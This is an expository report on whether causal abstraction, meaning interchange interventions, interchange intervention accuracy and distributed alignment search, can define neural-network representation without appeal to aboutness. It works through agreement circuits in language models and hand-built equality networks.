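# Causal abstraction and whether it can define representation in neural networks without appeal to aboutness

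## What it means to say that a network represents something

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a complicated system, such as a neural network, carries out a simple algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for computing each variable's value from the values of others, and matches its variables to parts of the network. The match holds if changing a variable has the same effect on the model's output as changing the matching part of the network has on the network's output. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, use such tests to support claims about what a network represents. But to represent something usually means to be about it, and how a physical state comes to be about anything is an old philosophical problem with no agreed answer. It is an open question whether causal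 abstraction can define "the network represents X" in causal and mathematical terms alone. If it can, researchers can keep such claims without waiting for that problem to be solved.

One example is the claim that some layer of a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It does this in stages, called layers, each of which uses the output of the one before to compute long lists of numbers, called activations. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. So something about "keys" must reach the position where the model predicts the verb.

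### What researchers do with the claim

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the route in pythia-1b, an openly available 16-layer model. They narrowed it down to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. Ten of the neurons respond strongly at the subject's position when the subject is plural, and Yao and colleagues think of them as plural detectors. The head carries the signal along a single dimension to the verb's position, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activations with average values, the model lost 78% of its preference for the right verb. When they used values from a twin sentence whose subject had the other number, the preference moved 83% of the way to what the twin sentence produces.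 On sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%.

The model picks the right verb because it registers the subject's number and uses it. This only partly explains its success. Yao and colleagues made several judgement calls in building the circuit, and they note that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

Researchers explain errors in the same terms. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to read a verb's number (singular or plural) from the activations of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The classifiers recovered the number from the upper layer's main activations about 90% of the time when the network chose the right verb, but only 62 to 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. In sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject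 and the verb, accuracy on the failed cases dropped below chance once the network had processed that noun. With two labels, a score below chance means the classifiers chose the wrong label more often than the right one, which suggests that the activations encoded the wrong number rather than none. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take the drop to mean that the information was lost.

The claim also yields predictions. If a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern of change across many activations) stands for subject number rather than just some English verb forms, it should have the same effect in another language. Using English sentences, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found such a direction in the output of one attention head of Gemma 2B. Adding it while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects changed the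 predicted verb to the plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other likely next words mostly stayed the same. How far this extends is still under study. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) covers 29 languages and five model families and reports that the mechanisms are only partly shared, with more sharing among languages whose verbs visibly agree with their subjects.

And the claim can justify an edit. Giulianelli and colleagues stopped their LSTM just after the subject, nudged its activations so that the classifier's reading moved towards the right number, and let it run on. The share of test sentences with the right verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. (The nudge made use of the known right answer for each sentence, so it demonstrates that these activations matter; it is not a repair that would work on new text.)

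Predicting and controlling a network's output requires only facts about cause and effect. Saying that the network failed because an activation had the *wrong* value also requires a value that the activation should have had, which a list of activations doesn't specify. The ordinary claim about representation supplies that standard, for example that the subject of a sentence was singular but the network represented it as plural.

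### Vehicle, content and aboutness

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle, and the content is that the river runs north of the town. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes the natural vehicle in a network to be the pattern of activations at some point in it, across all the inputs that make up a task. In the running example, the content is either that the subject is singular or that it is plural.

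Interpretability researchers often fail to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay written for them by a philosopher, collects passages in which "feature" means something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and passages in which the same authors use it to mean something in the picture, such as a curve. The confusion matters because claims about vehicle and claims about content need different evidence. The work on pythia-1b provides detailed evidence about the vehicle, including which neurons and which head are involved and how many dimensions it has. It is less clear what in that work makes the content "the subject is plural" rather than "the verb should be a plural form". The plural detectors are also about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns, so it is unclear whether low activity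 means "singular" or only "no plural noun here".

Philosophers use "aboutness", or "intentionality", to mean having a content. Intentionality in this sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. *Locating representations in the brain*, the introduction to a collection of papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, traces the modern notion to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 used it to distinguish the mental from the physical. A thought about the Tooth Fairy has a content even though the Tooth Fairy does not exist. A state that is about something can also be true or false of it, or accurate or inaccurate, and explanations of error rely on this part of aboutness.

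Much of the aboutness in the world comes from the minds of people who use signs. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The sign ">", for example, means "greater than" because mathematicians introduced it for that purpose and people have used it that way since. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows another example from Peter Wallis. A rock hangs from a tree at an Australian club, beside a notice explaining that it is raining if the rock is wet and windy if the rock swings. Any other rock would get just as wet, so nothing in the rock itself makes it a weather instrument.

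Minds cannot all get their contents from an interpreter, because that would start a regress of interpreters. Some states must therefore have original intentionality, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that large language models have contents of their own, beyond any that outside interpreters and social conventions give them. That position is contested. The alternative is that "plural" is only a label that a researcher has given to some neurons.

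### Why correlation is too weak

The easiest way to get evidence that a layer represents grammatical number is to train a probe. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the procedure, researchers run the model on many sentences, record the activations at the chosen layer, and label each record with the property of interest, here "singular" or "plural". They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations, and measure its accuracy. In information-theoretic terms, this estimates the mutual information between the activations and the property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

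A good score shows that the subject's number can be decoded from the layer, but not that anything in the network uses it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing, which measures information but not use unless researchers add interventions as a check. In one of the experiments in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), decoding accuracy rose after layer 7, as if the information about number became available there. Yet disabling the candidate circuits did not reduce agreement performance by much at any layer, so the causal evidence for this explanation was weak. Several circuits may have been doing the same job, so that losing one made little difference. Researchers could not tell from the probe alone whether this was the case or whether nothing in the network used the information.

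This problem is worse in larger models. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a recent proof that the number of spurious correlations between a model's activations and any target property increases with the model's size. For nearly any property, a large enough network will therefore have some activations that correlate with it.

The other gap, explaining how a state can misrepresent, is harder to close. Suppose that "The key to the cabinets" puts the layer into the state that normally goes with plural subjects, and the model continues with "are". We would like to call that a mistake. But if a state represents whatever it correlates with, then this one represents that the subject is either plural *or singular and followed by a plural noun*, which is true here. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In his example, a horse in poor light sets off the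 brain state that dogs normally set off, and nothing in the causal story rules out that the state means "dog or horse in poor light". Information in the strict sense leaves even less room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it *is* so. On looser, statistical notions, a state can occur when the property is absent, but this counts as noise in the correlation, which isn't enough to make the state false.

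Correlation also cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. *Locating representations in the brain* repeats W. V. Quine's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. They are the same creatures, so whatever correlates with having a heart also correlates with having kidneys, but thinking that a creature has a heart is different from thinking that it has kidneys. Grammar has many such pairs. For example, in the kind of grammatical English these tests use, a plural subject always comes with a plural verb. An intervention helps show whether a network uses a state, since it shows that the state makes a difference downstream, but it does not automatically separate two properties that would make the same difference.

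Harding sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models (2025)* omits the third condition on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce robust success within a particular task, so accuracy and inaccuracy explain nothing by themselves. That may well be right about how to *detect* a representation, but anyone who attributes a model's failure on a sentence to a wrong value still has to say what "wrong" means.

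### How far scientists differ over the word

"Representation" has no settled scientific use. In *Use and usability*, a collaboration across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) allow that there may be no single concept that even they could all agree on. They sort existing usage into three levels.

At the loosest level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. Any non-constant function of the data qualifies, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This is close to everyday usage in machine learning, where, as Harding notes, "representation" is often just another word for an activation. But this definition doesn't distinguish correct representations from mistaken ones. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches to the wrong side. The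 person's visual system carries exactly as much information as before, so nothing at this level counts as a misrepresentation.

A stricter usage requires the information to be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals and in a format that a simple decoder can read. This usage allows for errors relative to a task. If a brain region's job is to find people, it makes an error when it responds to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. However, scientists decide what the task is and which decoders count as simple, and Baker and colleagues concede that usability gives no way to settle disputes over those choices.

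In the strictest usage, a state represents something only if it has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. A state then misrepresents when it produces behaviour that would have been appropriate in different circumstances, such as grasping at an object that isn't there. This usage best fits the explanations of agreement errors, but it doesn't settle what a state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at them, but they still debate what its activity represents.

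The word "represents" is vague enough that one researcher can truthfully say a layer represents number while another truthfully denies it. Sprevak and Fallon report an argument by Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa that this vagueness is useful, because it lets neuroscientists build theories before anyone knows what the finished explanations will look like. But a definition meant to replace the claim that a network represents something must replace a specific version of that claim. The agreement studies rely on the demanding version, which requires actual use and the possibility of error.

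### Eliminating, reducing or replacing

One response is to give up the claim that the network represents something. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed to build intelligent machines without representations of the world, on the principle that the world is its own best model. Müller doubts that Brooks did without them, since the robots had internal states that depended on their sensors and one robot built a map. On his reading, Brooks abandoned central control. A milder version of the idea is current in neuroscience. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise them, John Krakauer and William Ramsey hold that a "causal mediator" between stimulus and behaviour would explain and predict as much as the representations that some of their colleagues posit, and they want a higher standard of evidence before anyone uses the word "representation". For language models, Harding leaves open an error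 theory, on which all talk of models representing linguistic properties is misleading. Someone who accepts this response can keep all the results of the interventions on pythia-1b, but can no longer say that the network mistook a singular subject for a plural one.

Another response takes content to be real and tries to identify the natural facts it consists in, a project philosophers call naturalising intentionality. Early attempts appealed to causes and correlations, with the results described above. Many later theories appeal to function, roughly what evolution or learning has shaped a state to do, and explain error as a failure of function. *Locating representations in the brain* concludes from this record that the more naturalistic a theory is, the less of intentional content it accounts for.

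Replacement is less ambitious than reduction but preserves more than elimination. It gives the sentence "this layer represents whether the subject is plural" a new meaning in purely causal and mathematical terms, a non-intentional reconstruction, without settling what content ultimately is. Assigning the wrong contents would make a reduction false, but a replacement fails only if it cannot do the job people wanted the old sentence to do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts the view behind such a project, that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation in which a computational model picks out the causal structure that matters. The test uses interchange interventions, which put activations from one input into the processing of another.

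None of the works above offers a checklist for judging whether a replacement has succeeded, but their arguments suggest three requirements, which this report will use.

1. The definition contains no semantic terms. "Means", "refers to", "is true of" and "correctly encodes" are all out, and so is any label, such as the name of a variable, that does the same work unannounced.
2. The network settles whether the definition applies, and what an investigator means by it makes no difference. Two researchers who examine the same network with different interpretations in mind must get the same verdict. Otherwise the content is derived, like that of the weather rock.
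3. The definition does the work of the original claim. It has to support the explanations of success, the predictions and the edits, and it has to pick out the cases in which the network has the subject's number wrong.

Each requirement is easy to meet if one neglects another. A correlation alone between activations and plural subjects can be described without semantic vocabulary and holds whatever anyone thinks about it, but it provides no standard for identifying an error in "The key to the cabinets are". A researcher can provide that standard by declaring that a certain activation pattern *means* "plural", but the declaration uses semantic vocabulary and depends on what the researcher thinks.

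## Causal abstraction and the interchange test

The definitions of causal abstraction use only variables, functions and interventions, so on the surface they meet the first requirement, which is to contain no semantic terms. A task with an obvious algorithm and a network small enough to run by hand help show how the definitions work.

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract reasoning. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. AA and BB do, because the objects match in each pair, and so do AB and CD, because the objects differ in each pair. AB and CC do not, because the objects differ in only one pair. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task while other primates and pigeons have not, and some researchers have argued that the task requires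 a symbolic system rather than a neural network. The obvious algorithm is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and then compare the two answers.

### Causal models and interventions

In symbols, a causal model is a pair $M = (V, F)$, where $V$ contains the variables and $F$ contains, for each variable $X$, the function $F_X$ that computes its value from the others. To run the model, one starts with the variables that depend on nothing else and computes the rest in order. $\mathrm{Run}(M)$ is the full list of values at the end. (The examples below have no loops, so each run has exactly one result.)

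The algorithm for hierarchical equality becomes a causal model with seven variables. Four of them, $A_1$ to $A_4$, are binary inputs, one per object. If $[S]$ equals 1 when the statement $S$ is true and 0 when it is false, the functions for the other three are

$$B_1=[A_1=A_2],\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2].$$

$B_1$ is 1 if the first pair of inputs match and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ is defined the same way for the second pair. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$ and 0 otherwise. On the input (0,0,1,0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$ and $C=0$.

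An intervention replaces a variable's function, usually with a constant. $M_{X\leftarrow x}$ is the model in which $X$ is fixed at $x$ and everything downstream of $X$ runs as usual. Setting $B_1$ to 0 on the input (0,0,1,0) makes $C$ equal to 1, although $A_1$ and $A_2$ are still equal. Supplying an input is also an intervention, on the variables that don't depend on any others.

A neural network fits the same definition. Each activation is a variable, and its function is typically a weighted sum of earlier activations followed by a simple non-linear step. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and set these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Researchers can therefore obtain all the low-level causal facts. The remaining question is when a much simpler model, such as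 the equality circuit, describes those facts faithfully.

### When one model abstracts another

Two models of the same system can have entirely different variables, so comparing them requires a translation. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) proposed that such models are consistent if their predictions about the effects of interventions agree, and formalized this as a relation called exact transformation.

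The relation uses two maps. One, $\tau$, translates a full state of the low-level model $L$ into a full state of the high-level model $H$. The other, $\omega$, translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ if, for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

The left side means: intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. The right side means: translate the intervention first, then run the high-level model. Both routes must end in the same state. (The map $\omega$ must also respect inclusion. If one intervention does everything another does and more, the same has to hold of their translations.)

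This is the deterministic version that Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) restates the original, probabilistic definition, which required the translated distribution of low-level outcomes under each intervention to equal the distribution of high-level outcomes under the matching intervention. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that a convenient choice of distribution could hide real differences between two models. They tightened the definition in stages, first moving to deterministic models, then letting $\tau$ determine which interventions matter, and then considering all the interventions possible in a model rather than a chosen list of allowed ones. They called the result strong abstraction.

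Their last and strictest notion, constructive abstraction, is the one that researchers took over for neural networks. Beckers and Halpern themselves considered it the cleanest of their definitions and arguably the easiest to use, though they expected the weaker ones to suit some applications better. It adds the requirement that each high-level variable have a separate part of the low-level system to itself. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the condition for a high-level model with $n$ variables: divide the low-level variables into $n+1$ blocks, one for each high-level variable and one for leftovers, and split $\tau$ into separate maps, one per block. If $\Pi_X$ is the block for the variable $X$ and $\pi_X$ is its map, the translation of a low-level state $v$ gives each high-level variable the value

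$$X=\pi_X(\text{the values of }\Pi_X\text{ in }v).$$

$H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ if the maps built in this way satisfy the exact transformation equation for every intervention that sets whole blocks to values their maps cover. Because the blocks do not overlap, a researcher can set the part of the network that matches $B_1$ without also setting the part that matches $B_2$.

Not every abstraction has this form. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not. The definitions also don't single out one high-level model. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* gives no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations of a model and denies that there is a "correct" one. This doesn't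 matter for checking whether two models are consistent, but it is a problem if the network alone is supposed to determine what it represents.

### A network built to match the circuit

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a tiny network for which the equality circuit is a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, $y$. Every unit after the inputs applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)=\max(0,n)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The units in the first hidden layer take differences within each pair:

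$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$
$$h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is above zero on any input, and their sum, $d_1=h_1+h_2$, is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Likewise, $d_2=h_3+h_4$ is the size of the difference between the last two. The second hidden layer compares these sums and also passes them on:

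$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1-d_2),\quad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2-d_1),\quad g_3=d_1,\quad g_4=d_2.$$

The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1+g_2-0.99\,g_3-0.99\,g_4)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1-d_2|-0.99(d_1+d_2)\big).$$

With binary inputs, $d_1$ and $d_2$ can each be only 0 or 1, which leaves four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $y$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
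| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case the sum inside the ReLU is −1.98, which becomes 0. An output of zero therefore goes with $C=1$, and a positive output with $C=0$. (With binary inputs the network would give the right answers without the −0.99 terms. They are needed in a larger version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, where each object is a pair of real numbers and two unequal pairs can differ by different amounts.)

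The alignment matches each $A_i$ to $x_i$, $B_1$ to the block $\{h_1,h_2\}$, $B_2$ to the block $\{h_3,h_4\}$, and $C$ to $y$. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover block. The maps are

$$\pi_{B_1}=[h_1=h_2],\qquad \pi_{B_2}=[h_3=h_4],\qquad \pi_C=[y\le 0],$$

and the input maps leave the values as they are. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of this kind combines three operations, and all three occur here. The researcher ignores some variables (the second hidden layer), merges others into groups ($h_1$ with $h_2$), and merges values. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) both count as $B_1=0$, so the circuit does not preserve which of the two objects had the larger value.

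The abstraction is exact. Over all inputs, the block $\{h_1,h_2\}$ takes only the values (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), as does $\{h_3,h_4\}$. The later layers depend only on the sum of each block. So any combination of these values that an experimenter puts into the two blocks falls under one of the four rows in the table, and the network's output matches the circuit's.

The restriction to values that actually occur matters because it excludes $h_1=h_2=1$, which no input produces. If an experimenter set both to 1, the rule $[h_1=h_2]$ would give $B_1=1$, "first pair same", but $d_1$ would be 2 and the network would respond as if the pair differed. The map $\pi_{B_1}$ therefore has to be undefined at (1,1). Beckers and Halpern required maps that cover every possible value, while Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps, so this network counts as a match under their definition.

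### The interchange test

An interchange intervention is a way of choosing values that do occur. It runs a model on one input, the base, while setting a variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. If $X(s)$ is the value of $X$ when the model runs on the source $s$, then the interchange intervention on the base $b$ is

$$M_{b,\;X\leftarrow X(s)}.$$

To test an alignment, a researcher performs an interchange intervention on a variable in the high-level model and on the matching block in the network, then compares the outputs.

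Suppose the base is (0,0,1,0), the source is (1,0,0,0), and we swap $B_1$. In the circuit, the base gives $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$ and $C=0$, and the source gives $B_1=0$. Putting the source's $B_1$ into the base run leaves $B_2=0$, so $B_1=B_2$ and $C$ changes from 0 to 1.

In the network, the base produces the first-layer activations (0,0,1,0) and the output 0.01, which translates to $C=0$. The source produces the first-layer activations (1,0,0,0). Replacing the first two activations of the base with those of the source gives (1,0,1,0). Then $d_1=1$ and $d_2=1$, the second layer is (0,0,1,1), and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1.98)=0$, which translates to $C=1$. The same swap therefore changes $C$ from 0 to 1 in both models.

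The source also has $C=0$ when it runs by itself, so the correct result of the swap is an answer that neither input produces alone. A block that merely carried over the source's final answer would fail. Yao and colleagues ran a test that is easier in this respect when they replaced activations between twin sentences in pythia-1b. The twins differ only in grammatical number, so a successful swap just reproduces the verb that the source sentence requires.

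The swap also means that the researcher doesn't need to decide in advance which activation values count as "same". Once the researcher has chosen the circuit, the blocks, and the maps for inputs and outputs, Geiger and colleagues obtain the remaining maps by running both models on the same inputs and mapping the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ on each input to the value of $B_1$ on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations in a block but different values of the high-level variable, no map exists and the abstraction does not hold.

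Matching $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone, instead of to $\{h_1,h_2\}$, produces such a failure. The unit $h_1$ is 0 both when $x_1=x_2$ and when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. With the same base as before and the source (0,1,0,0), the circuit's output again changes to 1. In the network, the swap replaces a 0 with a 0, so the output still translates to $C=0$.

A single failure refutes an exact match, but researchers usually want to know how close a match is. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the two outputs agree:

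$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)}\Big[\pi_C\big(\text{output of }L_{b,\;\Pi_X\leftarrow\Pi_X(s)}\big)=\text{output of }H_{b,\;X\leftarrow X(s)}\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of base-and-source pairs, and the high-level model gets the translated versions of both inputs. For the equality network there are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, so 256 swaps of $B_1$. The correct alignment gets all of them right, for an IIA of 100%. The alignment with $h_1$ alone gets 176 right, or 69%. An alignment with something that had no effect on the output would get 50%, because in half of the pairs the source has the same value of $B_1$ as the base. An IIA of 69% may sound respectable, but here it belongs to a plainly wrong hypothesis.

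IIA is one of several ways to grade a match. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt had already defined approximate matches in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), using the largest distance between the two models' results over all interventions. Geiger and colleagues generalise this to any measure of similarity, any probability distribution over interventions, and any way of summarising the scores. IIA scores each swap by whether the two models' outputs match, then averages the scores. An average is less strict than a maximum. With an IIA of 99%, the remaining 1% could be scattered noise, or it could be one rare kind of sentence on which the alignment always fails. IIA also compares only outputs, while the equation for exact transformation covers every variable in the high-level model. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to the rate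 at which the two models give the same answers.

Researchers can check a small network exhaustively. In the larger equality network, with three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the match for all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so its reported IIA is an estimate from a sample of sentences and depends on which ones the researchers chose.

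### From formal theory to trained networks

Interpretability researchers began using interchange interventions, which many call activation patching, in 2020. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected them to constructive abstraction and set out a three-stage method: write a causal model as a hypothesis, search for an alignment with parts of the network, and test the alignment with swaps. The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$ and stores the sum at some location. If so, replacing the value at that location for the base input (1,2,3) with the value for the source input (4,5,6) should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

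They applied the method to a difficult test of logical inference between pairs of sentences, with examples generated by a known tree-shaped algorithm. A classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, reached 88% accuracy on the hardest version of the test, and an LSTM reached 46%. Using the swaps, they found part of the algorithm in the BERT-based classifier and none in the LSTM. This made it plausible that the BERT-based classifier did well because it had learned something like the algorithm, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

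Geiger and colleagues also argue that an alignment ascribes information to part of a network only on causal grounds. A probe, by contrast, can find information that has no causal role, as they show with a simple network. In the adding network, activations at the location for $x+y$ might correlate with $z$, but if the test succeeds, $z$ is not part of what the location contributes to the answer.

In 2025, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to a wider class of interventions and used it to describe many existing methods, including activation patching, probing and steering. Describing the methods in the same terms makes their differences easier to see. Steering, for instance, pushes activations in a chosen direction to change a model's behaviour, and this can move them to values that no input would produce. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering may reveal how to control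 a network's reasoning without revealing how the network reasons.

### Why trained networks need an alignment map

The hand-built network keeps $B_1$ and $B_2$ in separate units because its designers put them there. Nothing in training requires this separation. Connectionist researchers found in the 1980s that training tends to spread each piece of information over many units, and that each unit then helps carry several pieces. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, they could not find a constructive abstraction that treated groups of its neurons as the variables.

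A two-unit example in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows what goes wrong. The task is logical "and": the answer is true only if both inputs are 1. The high-level model copies the inputs into two intermediate variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and combines them. The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees to get its hidden activations,

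$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is above zero. It gets all four inputs right. Now match $V_1$ to $h_1$, and take the base (0,1) and the source (1,1). In the high-level model, swapping $V_1$ gives 1 and 1, so the answer should become "true". In the network, $h_1$ is 0.60 on the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 on the base, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The test fails because $h_1$ carries a mixture of both inputs.

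The hidden layer contains all the information, but along directions at an angle to the neuron axes. Turning the axes back by 20 degrees gives the new coordinates $Y_1=x_1$ and $Y_2=x_2$. Swapping $Y_1$ and converting the result back into activations gives $h_1=0.60$ and $h_2=1.28$. Then 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the output is "true", as the high-level model predicts.

An alignment map is any invertible function that re-describes activations in this way. Since it is invertible, it discards nothing, and the network after re-description computes exactly what it did before. If $\varphi$ is the alignment map and $\varphi(L)$ is the re-described network, then

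$$H\text{ is a distributed abstraction of }L\text{ if }H\text{ is a constructive abstraction of }\varphi(L)\text{ for some }\varphi\text{ in }\mathcal{C},$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a class of permitted maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls this relation abstraction-under-translation and proposes it as the definition of what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm.

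Intervening on a re-described variable changes part of what several neurons carry and leaves the rest alone. Setting neurons to constants cannot do this, so Geiger and colleagues (2025) needed a wider class of interventions. They use the digits of a number as an analogy. Setting the tens digit to 4 turns 273 into 243, while the normal computation still determines the other digits. Setting the tens and units digits gives the same result in either order, and if someone sets the tens digit twice, only the second setting counts. Geiger and colleagues require both properties before they treat a set of operations as interventions on distinct variables.

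Whether one circuit implements another can depend on which maps the class $\mathcal{C}$ permits. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes a second equality circuit that compares the first pair, $D_1=[A_1=A_2]$, but computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four inputs. No variable in it holds the result of comparing the second pair. However, the map from $(D_1,D_2)$ to $(D_1,[D_1=D_2])$ is invertible, and its second output is exactly $B_2$. If $\mathcal{C}$ includes that map, the second circuit implements the first. It is not obvious that it should, and the problem grows with more flexible non-linear maps. Most work on language models has permitted only linear maps, usually rotations.

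### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the alignment map from examples. Earlier studies had tested candidate groups of neurons one at a time, which quickly becomes impractical. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and testing them all would take 19 years at the measured rate of roughly one second per candidate. DAS instead uses gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment used to train neural networks.

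1. Train the network on the task, then freeze it. The network had three layers and saw 1.92 million examples, with each object given as a random vector. It reached 100% accuracy, including on objects it had not seen in training.
2. Choose the high-level model, the layer to examine, and the size of the block for each high-level variable. These choices stay fixed during the search. With a layer of 16 neurons, a researcher might give $B_1$ and $B_2$ two dimensions each and leave the other 12 alone.
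3. Generate examples for the search. Each consists of a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap, and the output that the high-level model gives after the swap.
4. Start from some rotation $R$ of the layer. Run the network on the base and the source, rotate both sets of activations, replace the chosen block of the base with that of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's and adjust $R$ to reduce the difference. Repeat over many examples.
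6. Measure IIA with the final rotation, preferably on bases and sources that the search did not use.

For a single source, the new activations in step 4 are

$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\big(P_0Rh_b+P_1Rh_s\big),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, $P_1$ keeps only the block for the variable under test, and $P_0$ keeps everything else. The quantity that step 5 reduces, the loss, is

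$$\mathrm{Loss}(R)=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{CE}\big(\text{network's output after the swap},\ \text{high-level model's output after the swap}\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the answer that the high-level model predicts. Training changes only $R$. A rotation cannot stretch or compress the space of activations, which limits how much the map itself can contribute to a match between the network and the high-level model. This limit does not rule out accidental matches, since DAS also raised IIA somewhat in untrained networks with very large hidden layers.

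In the first layer of the trained network, with eight of 16 dimensions for each variable, the search found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 for the full equality circuit. The IIA fell to 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 0.88 with one. The best block of neurons that Geiger and colleagues found by direct search reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. By the third layer, every method scored close to chance (0.50), as one would expect if the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer.

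These figures come from the same examples that the search used, and each is the best of three runs, although the researchers also generated 19,200 test examples. Reusing those examples is unlikely to matter much for this network, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise 640,000 examples. The paper's second experiment used at most 24,000 examples and a layer of BERT with 768 dimensions, for which a rotation has almost 295,000 adjustable numbers. That rotation could in principle fit accidents of the sample, so a figure from held-out examples would be much stronger evidence.

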